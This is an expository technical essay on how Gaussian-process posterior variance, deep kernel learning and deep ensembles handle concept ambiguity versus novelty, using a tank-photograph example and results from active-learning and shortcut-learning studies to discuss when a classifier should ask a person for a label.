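Most software doesn't average over kernels. scikit-learn's *Gaussian Processes*, the guide to part of a widely used Python library, explains that the program fits the hyperparameters by maximising the logarithm of the evidence. As Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, shows, this has a closed form:

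log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + s²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is higher when the labels fit the kernel's assumptions. The second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit a wide range of labels. After choosing a kernel, the program computes v for that kernel alone, which leaves out the variance between kernels. Under A, the type and brightness kernels tie, so the program would choose one arbitrarily and predict either +1 or −1 with a variance of 0.

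A similar tie occurs when a program fits continuous settings. A squared exponential kernel can have a separate length scale for each feature, here ℓₜ for type and ℓ_b for brightness. The training pictures differ equally in both features, so the evidence depends only on the sum 1/ℓₜ² + 1/ℓ_b². The following settings have the same sum and therefore, without noise, the same evidence.

| Length scale for type | Length scale for brightness | Mean under A | v at the test picture |
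|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Very long | +1 | 0 |
| Very long | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.00 |

Under A, the evidence favours a short length scale for at least one feature but doesn't determine which. The reported variance can therefore be anything from 0 to its prior value, depending on where the search began. The scikit-learn guide notes that the evidence may have several local maxima and suggests restarting the search from other settings, but restarts can't decide between settings whose evidence is exactly equal.

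Under B, the evidence rises as both length scales grow, because a constant function explains two equal labels well. The mean at the test picture then approaches +1 and the variance approaches 0. Fitting the kernel therefore makes v depend on the labels, and here it removes a false alarm. Fitting fails under A, where several explanations remain possible and the program keeps only one.

### Asking questions with many kernels at once

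The alternative is to keep many settings, in proportion to their posterior probability. Riis, Antunes and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes*, tested this for active learning, in which a program chooses which inputs to have labeled. They point out that small data sets often support two very different settings. One has a long length scale and high noise, so most of the variation is noise around a smooth curve. The other has a short length scale and low noise, so the curve itself is wiggly.

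They used six standard simulators with one to six inputs. They repeated each experiment ten times, starting each run with three labelled points and adding one at a time. After every new label, they sampled 1,500 hyperparameter settings from the posterior. The table gives the average improvement over a program that always labels the point with the highest posterior variance. They measured improvement by the area under the learning curve, which reflects the speed of learning as well as the final result.

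| Where the program asks | Improvement in evidence | Improvement in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average variance within kernels | 16% | 5% |
| Highest variance between kernels | 41% | 9% |
| Highest sum of the two | 29% | 12% |
| Highest mutual information with the hyperparameters | −8% | −49% |

The variance between kernels worked best for its intended purpose, finding hyperparameters that explain the data. The sum was slightly better for prediction and more dependable, beating the baseline on all six simulators, while the variance between kernels gave larger errors than the baseline on two. Even a program that has identified the right kernel must still learn the function's values where there is no data, and the label-independent variance helps with that.

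A seventh simulator, based on motorcycle crash data, had noise that varied from input to input, but every candidate kernel assumed constant noise. The program that chose its questions by the variance between kernels concentrated them in a middle region where the kernels disagreed, and did poorly. Adding the variance within kernels corrected this by spreading the questions out.

The last row of the table uses a score that Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, call Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Here the score is the mutual information between a new label and the hyperparameters, which is how much learning the label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the hyperparameters. Houlsby and colleagues suggest making the hyperparameters the main target when they control which features matter. *Active Learning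 of Linear Embeddings for Gaussian Processes* (2013) uses a similar approach to find the directions in input space on which a function depends. It contrasts this with requesting labels wherever the variance is highest, which considers each point on its own.

In the tank example with two kernels and no noise, this score is zero under B. Under A it is one bit, because the label of the cloudy Soviet tank would reveal which feature matters. The score passes the test even though it did badly on most of the simulators. Riis and colleagues suggest that it may not suit Gaussian process regression, although on one simulator it gave the largest improvement in evidence. It can also detect when kernels predict the same mean with different variances. *Self-Correcting Bayesian Optimization through Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) notes that comparing means alone, as the variance between kernels does, misses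 such disagreement.

### Yes-or-no labels

When the labels are classes, Gaussian noise is no longer a sensible assumption. Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, instead put a Gaussian process prior on a latent (hidden) function f and use the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), to convert its value into the probability of the label +1. When f is 0, both labels are equally likely, and when f is 3, the label +1 has a probability of about 95%.

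The posterior for f is then no longer Gaussian. Williams and Barber used the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. In the form given by Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, the latent variance at a new input is

k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + W⁻¹)⁻¹kₓ

This is the regression formula with W⁻¹ in place of s²I. W is a diagonal matrix whose entries, for the logistic function, are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the fitted probability of the label +1 at the i-th training input. Each label therefore acts like a measurement with noise variance 1/(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), which is 4 if pᵢ is 0.5 and about 100 if pᵢ is 0.99. The fitted probabilities depend on the labels, so the posterior variance does too.

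The direction of the effect is unexpected. Suppose f has a prior variance of 4 at some input, and ten people label that input.

| Labels at the input | Latent variance (Laplace) | Latent variance (exact) | Standard deviation of the probability | Mutual information with the next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.33 bits |
| Ten the same | 1.15 | 1.30 | 0.07 | 0.04 bits |
| Five of each | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.06 bits |

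The latent variance is about three times as high when all ten labels agree as when they split evenly. Ten identical labels are enough to tell that f is well above or below zero, but not whether the probability is 95% or 99.9%, and those correspond to very different values of f. An even split keeps f close to zero. The variance of the probability itself is higher for the even split, because the difference between 95% and 99.9% is small on that scale. Nickisch and Rasmussen show a one-dimensional example in which the uncertainty about f is smallest at the decision boundary. A system that asked for help when the latent variance was high would tend not to ask about inputs where the two classes meet.

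An even split isn't concept ambiguity either. Ten people have already judged this input and disagreed, so one more answer would settle little. Houlsby and colleagues' score is the mutual information between the class label y and the latent function f, which equals the entropy of the predicted label minus the average entropy that would remain if f were known. After an even split, the first term is 1 bit, its maximum, but the second is 0.94 bits, so the score is only 0.06 bits. The score is high only if the label is uncertain on average while individual functions predict different labels with high confidence.

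If the probability comes from the Gaussian cumulative distribution function Φ instead of the logistic function, the score has a good closed-form approximation:

h(Φ(m/√(v + 1))) − C · exp(−m²/(2(v + C²))) / √(v + C²)

Here m and v are the latent mean and variance at the new input, h(p) is the entropy in bits of a label with probability p, and C is about 1.04. When v is zero, the two terms nearly cancel for any m. The labels affect the score through both m and v.

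*Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) explains the same score as a preference for inputs where the model is uncertain because of "diverging hypotheses". But in regression with a fixed kernel, the score equals ½ log(1 + v(x)/s²), so it ranks inputs in the same order as the posterior variance and does not depend on the labels.

In experiments by Houlsby and colleagues, choosing inputs by the score required fewer labels on average than every other method they compared. They also built a data set with a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes. Choosing the inputs with the highest label entropy worked poorly there because it didn't account for how noisy the labels were.

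For the tank pictures, though, yes-or-no labels make almost no difference. With the kernel 1 + tt′ + bb′ and the Laplace approximation, the latent variance at the cloudy Soviet tank is 2.72 under A and 2.69 under B, and the mutual information is 0.27 bits under A and 0.26 bits under B. The kernel allows the same functions, c + αt + βb, whichever kind of label is used, and they leave this picture undecided under both labellings. The score measures disagreement only among the functions the kernel allows, so those have to include the right hypotheses.

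Exact values also depend on the approximation. Houlsby and colleagues tested how much information a program loses by choosing its question with an approximate posterior. On one cancer data set, the Laplace approximation, which the scikit-learn classifier uses, lost 42% of the information available from the best question, while expectation propagation lost 8%. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, also found that expectation propagation worked better, and Nickisch and Rasmussen recommend it unless computing time is very short.

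### Reading a class from a regression model

People often treat classification as regression on numerical labels. The prediction then depends on the labels through the mean m(x), even though v(x) ignores them. If the answer is the sign of f(x), the probability of a positive answer is Φ(m(x)/√v(x)). In the example with training inputs at 0.2 and 0.8, the probability at 0.5 is 50% if the labels are opposite and about 4% if both are −1. For the cloudy Soviet tank and the kernel 1 + tt′ + bb′, it is 50% under A and 76% under B.

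This difference is in the right direction, but a probability of 50% has several possible causes. An input far from all the data has a mean near zero and so a probability near 50%. So does an input that five people labelled one way and five the other. The probability can also be badly wrong if the kernel is wrong, as it was in the tank example when brightness had the larger numbers.

Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, used the same idea with the kernels of infinitely wide networks. For photographs in ten classes, they fitted one function per class, labelling each photograph 1 if it belonged to that class and 0 otherwise. They then repeatedly drew a value for each class from the posterior, and used the fraction of draws in which a class had the highest value as its probability. The ten functions have the same posterior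 variance, so the labels affect these probabilities only through the means.

They also built a proper classifier by placing the infinite network's Gaussian process prior on the latent functions and sampling from the resulting posterior. The next table compares it with ordinary trained networks of the same convolutional design. All models were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the unfamiliar images showed house numbers. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

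| Model | Accuracy on photographs | Calibration error on photographs | Mean confidence on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 57.6% | 0.283 | 0.72 |
| Infinite-width classifier | 60.9% | 0.031 | 0.46 |

Adlam and colleagues conclude that the usual training procedure contributes to the poor calibration of ordinary networks. The infinite-width classifier is less confident on house numbers. But its low calibration error means that its average confidence on ordinary photographs is between 0.58 and 0.64, so a confidence of 0.46 is a fairly weak warning for pictures that belong to none of the ten classes. The comparison also tests for novelty and noise in the images, and includes no case in which two concepts fit the training labels but would label a familiar-looking picture differently.

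### Probing a network for concepts

Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, start from a case of that kind. Suppose someone sees an olive in a martini glass and learns that it is a "blicket". An olive on a tree is also a blicket if the word means "olive", but not if it means something served in cocktails. They contrast this with the question of whether an olive is a fruit. Only about 60% of people say yes, and further examples won't change that, because the concept is fuzzy.

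A probe is a small classifier that takes a trained network's internal activations as inputs, to test which concepts the network represents. Wang and colleagues use a Gaussian process as the probe, which gives a distribution over classifiers. From it they compute the expected probability of a positive label, the fuzziness of the label, and what they call episteme, which is high when the distribution of the probability is narrow. For "fruit", the probe gave olives a probability of 57% with an episteme of 2.3. For "blicket", it gave the olive on the tree 91% with an episteme of only 0.49. The low episteme is appropriate, because the answer is provisional. But a single example can still strongly affect the estimated probability, here 91%, when the network represents the two pictures similarly.

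The probe's latent variance depends on the labels, because the method converts each label into two noisy measurements and the label determines which is precise. As with the Laplace approximation, labels that agree leave more variance than labels that disagree. With the settings used in most of the experiments, the prior variance is 4.8. Two positive labels at the same input reduce it to 0.89, while one positive and one negative label reduce it to 0.31.

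Wang and colleagues tested the probe on fuzziness by randomly flipping labels, and its probabilities matched the true rates better than an ensemble of linear classifiers did. They tested it on novelty by mixing real images with random noise and using the latent variance as the score. It did about as well as the best specialised method on each task. They didn't test the blicket kind of uncertainty as systematically.

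The tank pictures suggest that it would be harder. The probe's kernel describes linear functions of the activations. If the activations were just tank type and brightness, the latent variance at the cloudy Soviet tank would be about 3.82 under A and 3.76 under B. The variance would be high because the combination is new, and it would hardly depend on which question the training labels answer.

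## Networks that learn their features from the labels

The posterior variance of an infinitely wide network does not depend on the labels, because training moves each weight so little that the network's kernel stays fixed. In networks of ordinary size, training changes the features that the hidden layers compute, in ways that depend on the labels. Inputs that started out similar can end up far apart, or the reverse. The labels therefore affect the network's effective kernel and, through it, the uncertainty. This could make the uncertainty sensitive to ambiguous concepts, or the uncertainty could fail to reflect them.

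### A Gaussian process on learned features

We can split a network into a feature extractor h, which contains all the hidden layers, and an output layer. Deep kernel learning replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process whose kernel compares features instead of raw inputs, k(h(x), h(x′)), and trains the extractor along with the hyperparameters. A cheaper method keeps an ordinary linear output layer, f(x) = wᵀh(x), and gives only its weights w a standard Gaussian prior. If H is the matrix whose rows are the features of the training inputs, the posterior variance is

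v(x) = h(x)ᵀ (I + HᵀH/s²)⁻¹ h(x)

In regression, once training has fixed the extractor h, the proof for fixed kernels applies again and the labels don't appear in the formula for v. So v can reflect an ambiguity only if h has kept the relevant features. In classification, the labels affect v through the fitted probabilities as well as through h, as in the previous section.

In the tank example, suppose a network has learned from the usual two training pictures under labelling A ("Is this a Soviet tank?"), and the new picture is again the cloudy Soviet tank. The table assumes no noise and uses a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1 on whatever features the network kept.

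| Features kept | v at the new picture | Mean under A |
|---|---|---|
| Type and brightness | 0.96 | 0 |
| The average of type and brightness | 0.35 | 0 |
| Brightness only | 0 | −1 |
| Type only | 0 | +1 |

If the network keeps only brightness, the new picture has the same features as the cloudy American tank, so the variance is 0 even though the prediction may be wrong. The last three rows all place the training pictures at −1 and +1, so they fit the labels equally well and have the same evidence. The training data therefore provide no basis for choosing the version that still gives a warning.

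Under labelling B ("Does this contain a tank?"), both labels are +1, so the network can fit them without learning any features. If it maps every picture to the same point, v is again 0. Feature learning has then removed the false alarm under B, but it may also have removed the correct alarm under A.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz et al., 2026) proposes a definition of epistemic uncertainty that would count this mistake. It is the excess loss of the predictor in use, averaged over all the functions that remain plausible. If the type rule and the brightness rule are equally plausible under A, a network that answers −1 has a squared error of 4 under one rule and 0 under the other, an average of 2. Half of this is the variance between the two rules and half comes from the network having settled on one of them, and the network's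 own v accounts for neither half.

### Why training merges inputs

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, explain why deep kernel learning tends to discard features. They call the problem feature collapse, and trace it to the training objective, which is the evidence or an approximation to it. If training can rescale the kernel and the noise freely, the term for fit in the log evidence ends up at −n/2 for n training inputs, whatever the features are. After that, the evidence can rise only if the determinant |K + s²I| in the penalty term falls, and the determinant approaches zero as features become copies of one another.

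The training objective favors merging inputs with equal labels and keeping inputs with different labels apart. With a noise variance of 0.1 and the training pictures at −1 and +1, moving both pictures to the same point makes B's labels 3.3 times as probable. It makes A's labels about 3,300 times less probable, because one point would then have two different labels. The objective doesn't depend on where the new picture goes, since that picture isn't in the training set.

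Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example in which the training data are two clusters of points in a plane, one for each class. An unconstrained feature extractor mapped the whole plane onto a single line. It mapped a point that had been far from both clusters to the same place as one of them, where a Gaussian process would have low posterior variance.

*Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) describes a related collapse, in which a kernel matched only to the labels shrinks to zero. To counter this, the paper adds a term that rewards a larger determinant, which the evidence penalizes. The kernel still collapses in directions where the pressure to compress is strong enough.

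### Keeping distances

Another remedy is to require the extractor to preserve distances approximately. Inputs that differ must then have different features, and a small change in the input can't cause a huge change in the features. Many networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input, so that each block computes x + g(x). Suppose g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α, with α less than 1. The block then changes the distance between two inputs by at most a fraction α of that distance, so two different inputs can't merge. After L blocks, as *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) sets out, the distances satisfy

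(1 − α)ᴸ |x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ (1 + α)ᴸ |x − x′|

Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on g during training by scaling down any weight matrix that could stretch a vector too much. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) combines this constraint with an approximate Gaussian process output layer.

For the tank pictures, one block with α = 0.5 is enough to restore the variance's warning about the new picture. The new picture starts 2 units from each training picture, so its features must be at least 1 unit from theirs. With a length scale of 1, its variance can't fall below 0.35. But the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Ten such blocks could stretch a distance by a factor of 58 or shrink it by a factor of about 1,000, and that much shrinking would again allow a variance of practically 0.

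van Amersfoort and colleagues compared two deep kernel methods with and without the constraint. They trained on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as the unfamiliar pictures. The scores have the same meaning as D'Angelo and Henning's, with 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one.

| Method | Score with constraint | Score without | Accuracy with constraint | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
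| SV-DKL | 0.959 | 0.498 | 95.7% | 93.6% |
| GPDNN | 0.958 | 0.876 | 95.6% | 93.7% |

The constrained and unconstrained versions also used different network designs, so the constraint may not account for all of the difference. Their version of GPDNN ran only 3% slower than an ordinary classifier, but the constraint limits the choice of architecture. Batch normalisation, a common component, can break the constraint by stretching distances up to twelvefold unless that component is normalised too.

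In a broader comparison, Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on data sets with real inputs and artificial labels, for which they could compute the correct posterior. SNGP was one of the two methods that came closest to the true uncertainty. Most methods tracked the variance of the plausible functions better than the full expected excess loss, because they did not account for the error of their own predictions.

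Neither experiment tests concept ambiguity, and the constraint isn't designed to detect it. In the tank example, the lower limit of 0.35 applies under both labellings, so it restores the false alarm under B as well as the correct one under A. The better the extractor preserves distances between inputs, the closer v comes to the label-independent measure of novelty that a fixed kernel gives. This also gives v the weaknesses of that measure, including its reliance on distances between raw images, which van Amersfoort and colleagues wanted the feature extractor to replace.

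### Variance starvation

The number of features can also limit the uncertainty, even if none of them collapse. SNGP approximates its Gaussian process with a finite set of random features, so it is a linear model in those features. Enough data will determine all the model's weights, and its variance then approaches zero everywhere, even in regions without training data. Researchers call this variance starvation.

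The formula for a Bayesian output layer shows the size of the effect. Suppose each input has D features whose squares sum to 1, and the n training inputs cover all D directions evenly. Then HᵀH is (n/D)I, and for every input

v = 1 / (1 + n/(Ds²))

With 640 features, 50,000 training pictures and s² = 0.1, this is about 0.001, however unfamiliar the picture is. In a one-dimensional experiment by van Amersfoort and colleagues, SNGP trained on 1,000 inputs gave very high uncertainty in a gap between them. When it was trained on a million inputs with the same gap, its uncertainty there was as low as near the data.

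Their own method summarises the training data with a small set of artificial inputs, called inducing points, and leaves the kernel unchanged. Its uncertainty in the gap stayed high. As with the linear kernel earlier, the low variance would be correct if the true function were a weighted sum of the available features. A trained network's features are a poor basis for that assumption, because the network learned them to predict the existing labels.

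### Ensembles in the feature-learning limit

Deep ensembles measure uncertainty by how much their members disagree, so they don't need a separate formula for it. Each member learns its own features, so different members could, in principle, learn different concepts. If some classified by tank type and others by brightness, they would disagree about the cloudy Soviet tank under A but not under B.

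There is some theoretical reason to doubt that this happens in very wide networks. The kernel stays fixed in the infinite-width limit when the output of a network with M hidden units is divided by the square root of M. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) studies a different limit, which for one hidden layer amounts to dividing by M, and in which the features continue to change during training. But the initial output is then an average of M independent terms with mean zero, so it tends to 0 as M grows, and every later training step becomes deterministic. All members of an ensemble therefore learn the same function, and their disagreement vanishes whatever the labels are.

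If the ensemble members train on both pictures at every step with squared error, they all predict 0 for the cloudy Soviet tank under A, exactly halfway between yes and no. Swapping type and brightness doesn't change the training pictures, so the predictions for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) must be equal. Reversing the signs of all inputs and labels doesn't change the training set either, so the two predictions must also be opposites. Both are therefore 0 for every member, and the variance across members is also 0. The ambiguity is visible in the mean, but only because the example treats type and brightness symmetrically. In real photographs, one of them is usually easier to learn.

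Some disagreement remains at finite width. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) gives its variance as proportional to 1/width, so a network ten times as wide should have about a tenth of the variance. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) finds that networks whose features change more are closer to their infinite-width limit. The disagreement then measures an effect of network size, as in the ensembles of random features that Dern and colleagues studied. A small value doesn't mean that the data determine the answer.

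Young reaches a similar conclusion from the training procedure. If training has a unique solution, every ensemble member converges to it, and disagreement disappears even if that solution is a hedge between several possibilities. If many solutions fit, the disagreement is noise from the random starting weights. Young illustrates this with a linear model whose starting weights have standard deviation α. For the tank pictures and the rule c + αₜt + α_b b, where c, αₜ and α_b are the trained weights, the variance at the new picture is 2α² under both labellings. Reducing α from 1 to 0.1 therefore reduces the variance from 2 to 0.02 with the same data.

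Ensembles can even fail to detect novel inputs. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, trained ten networks on separate clusters of points, and their predictions agreed in the gaps between the clusters. Adding a fixed random function to each network kept the uncertainty high there if the function varied enough across the gap. Random functions from ReLU networks were nearly straight lines and didn't help.

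### Does disagreement shrink in larger models?

Kirsch (2024) reports in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that disagreement falls as models grow. The simplest case is an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Averaging more networks within each member brings the members closer to the same average, so the disagreement between them tends to zero. The networks within each member still disagree as much as before, but averaging hides this disagreement.

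Kirsch suggests that a wide network may do something similar internally, by averaging over many units. In an experiment with ten-member ensembles trained on MNIST digits, ensembles of wider networks had similar accuracy, but their members disagreed less, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing. Yet these ensembles were slightly better at telling clothing from digits. That task depends on how the pictures rank by uncertainty, and the ranking can improve even when every value falls. A system that asks for help when uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold would still ask less often with wider networks.

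Kirsch presented the explanation as a hypothesis and tested it by training masks that selected ten smaller networks from one wide network. These networks disagreed almost as much as a separately trained ensemble. This shows that the wide network contains varied parts, but the masks were also trained to make the parts differ, so the result is weak evidence that averaging caused the fall.

Kirsch also links the fall to the neural tangent kernel and says that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function. That is true if the starting function is zero. In the ordinary infinite-width limit, the ensemble members still differ randomly on inputs away from the training data, which is why the ensemble variance for the cloudy Soviet tank was 1.70 earlier. The feature-learning limit fits the hypothesis better.

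Some architectures reduce disagreement for other reasons. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks that make predictions for graphs, such as molecules or road networks, by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring nodes. They used eight data sets, with ensembles of five networks in the main experiments.

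| Measurement | Graph networks | Earlier results in computer vision |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in likelihood over one network, classification | Below 1% | About 20% |
| Gain in likelihood over one network, regression | Typically about 5%, at most 14% | About 20% |
| Ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance, regression | Well below 1 | About 5 |

Most of the gain in regression came from slightly more accurate predictions, not better uncertainty estimates. On a road network, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were so overconfident that a constant prediction with a constant variance had a better likelihood. A Gaussian process on the same graph did best. The ensemble members computed nearly the same function, but they had different weights, since averaging the weights generally gave a worse network.

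Vieira and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If all members fit the labelled nodes exactly, their differences are zero there. If their predictions also change little between neighbours, the differences can't grow much elsewhere. They measure change by the energy, the sum of squared differences across the graph's edges, and prove that the total variance of the predictions is at most

(ρ − E_min) / λ

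Here ρ is an upper limit on the members' average energy, E_min is the lowest energy that fits the labels, and λ is larger when the graph connects unlabelled nodes well to labelled ones. The labels affect the bound through E_min, much as they did for functions with a limited norm. Suppose three nodes are in a row, the two end nodes are labelled, and ρ = 3. If the end labels are −1 and +1, the variance in the middle is at most 0.5, but if both are −1, it can be as high as 1.5. For the same ρ, the members can therefore disagree less in the case that most people would call undecided.

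### Two features that predict equally well

The most direct test of concept ambiguity is to train an ensemble on data in which two features predict the label perfectly, then show it inputs for which they conflict. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained 100 image classifiers on each of three data sets in which every feature studied predicted the training labels perfectly. They then tested each network on inputs for which the features disagreed, to find which feature it followed most closely.

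| Data set | Equally predictive features | Share of networks following each |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | Colour, orientation, scale, shape | Colour 100%, others 0% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Ethnicity, age, gender | Ethnicity 100%, others 0% |
| Faces (CelebA) | Pale skin, oval face | Pale skin 100%, oval face 0% |

None of the 300 networks relied mainly on another feature. The classification records only the strongest feature, so some networks may have partly used others. But an ensemble whose members all classify by colour will mostly agree about a shape in a misleading colour, even though the training data can't determine whether colour or shape is the right concept. In the tank example, all members would use brightness and classify the cloudy Soviet tank as American with high confidence.

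*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains such preferences by treating learning as compression. A complex feature takes more information to describe, so a network learns it only if the feature shortens the description of the labels by more than that extra amount. The theory predicts that networks move from simple to complex features as the data grow. But if a simple feature predicts every label perfectly, the complex one saves nothing, and more data of the same kind won't lead the network to learn it.

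Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, found a seemingly opposite result. They grouped the digits 1 to 9 into three classes and coloured every training image according to its class. They tested ensembles of three networks on uncoloured images of the digit 0, which had not appeared in training. Among the most uncertain fifth of predictions, disagreement was close to its maximum, with each network highly confident in a different class. When the training images were uncoloured, disagreement varied much more.

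This shows that a shortcut can make an ensemble disagree strongly, but it doesn't test for concept ambiguity. The test images had no colour, so the networks could all have learned to rely on colour and still differ in how they treat an image without it. Their accuracy on uncoloured digits from the training classes supports this reading. It was only 41%, when guessing would give 33%, so the networks had learned little about shape. The closest equivalent in the tank example would be a picture brighter or darker than any in the training set, not a Soviet tank under cloud. A test for concept ambiguity would need an image with the shape of one class and the colour of another, and the experiments didn't include one.

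The networks disagreed less when Wimmer and colleagues reduced the shortcut to a single coloured pixel. With a perfect shortcut, the networks agreed more as training continued. Wimmer and colleagues note that the networks need not conflict if they all adopt the same shortcut.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, show the danger of such agreement in a simulated robot task. They trained three networks to predict what happens when a robot pushes a block, using image features from a fixed, pretrained network. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual value, but disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times its usual value. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the block's motion, increased disagreement more than any change in friction did. The networks relied on the pusher's movement and ignored the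 block's response, where a change in friction would be visible. Khan and Šiljak conclude that more varied random starts wouldn't help, because none of the networks represents the change.

Training each member on different data may not help either. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, separated disagreement due to random training from disagreement due to resampling the data, and found that random training usually contributed more. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) reports that, on some medical image data sets, ensembles trained on different subsets matched disagreement between human annotators better than ensembles that differed only in their random starts. But under labelling A, every subset of the tank photographs contains only sunny Soviet tanks and cloudy American ones, so brightness is a perfect shortcut in all of them.

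Changing the architecture can change which features a network relies on. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on images that combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, where either half was enough to predict the label. Ordinary ReLU networks relied mostly on the digit. Networks whose activation functions were optimised for one half relied more on that half. Ordinary networks therefore agree partly because they share a design, and the members of an ensemble still share it if they differ only in their random initialisation.

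## Using posterior variance to decide when to ask a person

The simplest approach is to set a threshold on the posterior variance v(x). The system asks a person for the label when v(x) is above the threshold and otherwise answers from the mean. This works when novelty and ambiguity occur together, but otherwise the system asks about the wrong inputs, and moving the threshold doesn't help.

### Four kinds of new input

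Suppose the cat classifier is trained only on house cats and dogs, and uses a noise-free Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel of length scale 1 on numerical features of the pictures. If the nearest training picture is at distance d, the posterior variance v is at most 1 − exp(−d²), because the other training pictures can only lower v. At a distance of 0.3, v is at most 0.09. For a picture many length scales from all the training pictures, v is close to 1.

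| New picture | Novel? | Ambiguous? | v | System with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another house cat | No | No | At most 0.09 | Answers correctly |
| Wildcat that looks like a tabby | No | Yes | At most 0.09 | Answers without asking |
| Dog seen by a thermal camera | Yes | No | About 1 | Asks needlessly |
| Lion seen by a thermal camera | Yes | Yes | About 1 | Asks with good reason |

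The system would ask about the wildcat only if the threshold were below 0.09. At that threshold, it would still ask about the thermal dog, and also about many ordinary house cats. Better calibration of the variance wouldn't solve the problem, because ranking the pictures by variance puts them in the wrong order.

The two errors also develop differently over time. While the kernel and noise level are fixed, a new training input never raises the posterior variance anywhere. Each answer to a needless question about a thermal picture lowers v for similar pictures, so those questions eventually stop. But once v at the wildcat is below the threshold, it stays there. If a user corrects the system about an almost identical wildcat, the correction changes the mean but lowers the variance further.

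Needless questions may be acceptable when they take little effort to answer and errors are serious. Failing to ask when a question is needed is harder to accept, and the worry isn't only theoretical. Taylor and colleagues report a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory prepared microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days. A classifier learned to tell the bugs apart very accurately because the bubbles in the slides were a different size each day. A later slide could combine a familiar bug with familiar bubbles from another day's batch. Whether v was high for that slide would depend on how the kernel weighted bugs and bubbles.

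### A list of questions fixed in advance

If the kernel and noise level are fixed, a system that always asks about the input with the highest v doesn't need any answers to decide what to ask next. Each question depends only on the training inputs and the earlier questions, so someone could write down the whole list before anyone provides a label. If the system stops when v is below some limit everywhere, the number of questions is also fixed in advance.

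With a fixed list, several people can label the inputs at the same time. In a Gaussian process with a known kernel, a fixed list can also reduce variance at least as much as any adaptive plan does on average. The final variance depends only on which inputs are labelled, and the best set of inputs is at least as good as the average over all the sets that the adaptive plan might produce.

For other kinds of function, a fixed list of questions can waste many of them. Suppose again that the answer is 1 at or above an unknown threshold between 0 and 1, and 0 below it. The Gaussian process with the same means and covariances has its highest variance at 1/2, then at 1/4 and 3/4, then at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, whatever the labels are. A system that uses the labels to choose each question can halve the range that could contain the threshold every time.

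| Number of labels | Range left for the threshold, fixed list | Range left, adapting to answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 7 | 1/8 | 1/128 |
| 15 | 1/16 | 1/32,768 |

Most of the questions on the fixed list are about places where the earlier answers have already settled the label.

An unknown kernel lies between these extremes. *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes* (Krause and Guestrin, 2007) studies when it helps to choose measurement sites, for instance along a river, in light of earlier measurements. Its analysis centres on a bound on how much this helps. We can derive a bound of this kind from entropy. The entropy of the measurements from an adaptive plan is at most the entropy of the kernel's identity plus the average entropy of the measurements once the kernel is known. Adapting doesn't help once the kernel is known, so if one fixed list of sites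 is best under every candidate kernel, adapting can gain at most the entropy of the kernel's identity. For two equally likely kernels, such as the type and brightness kernels, that is one bit. The gain can be larger if the best list differs between kernels.

In the tank example, that one bit determines whether the label means tank type or brightness. Krause and Guestrin's method first explores to reduce uncertainty about the kernel, then chooses measurements almost as if the kernel were known. They prove that the number of measurements needed for exploration grows only logarithmically.

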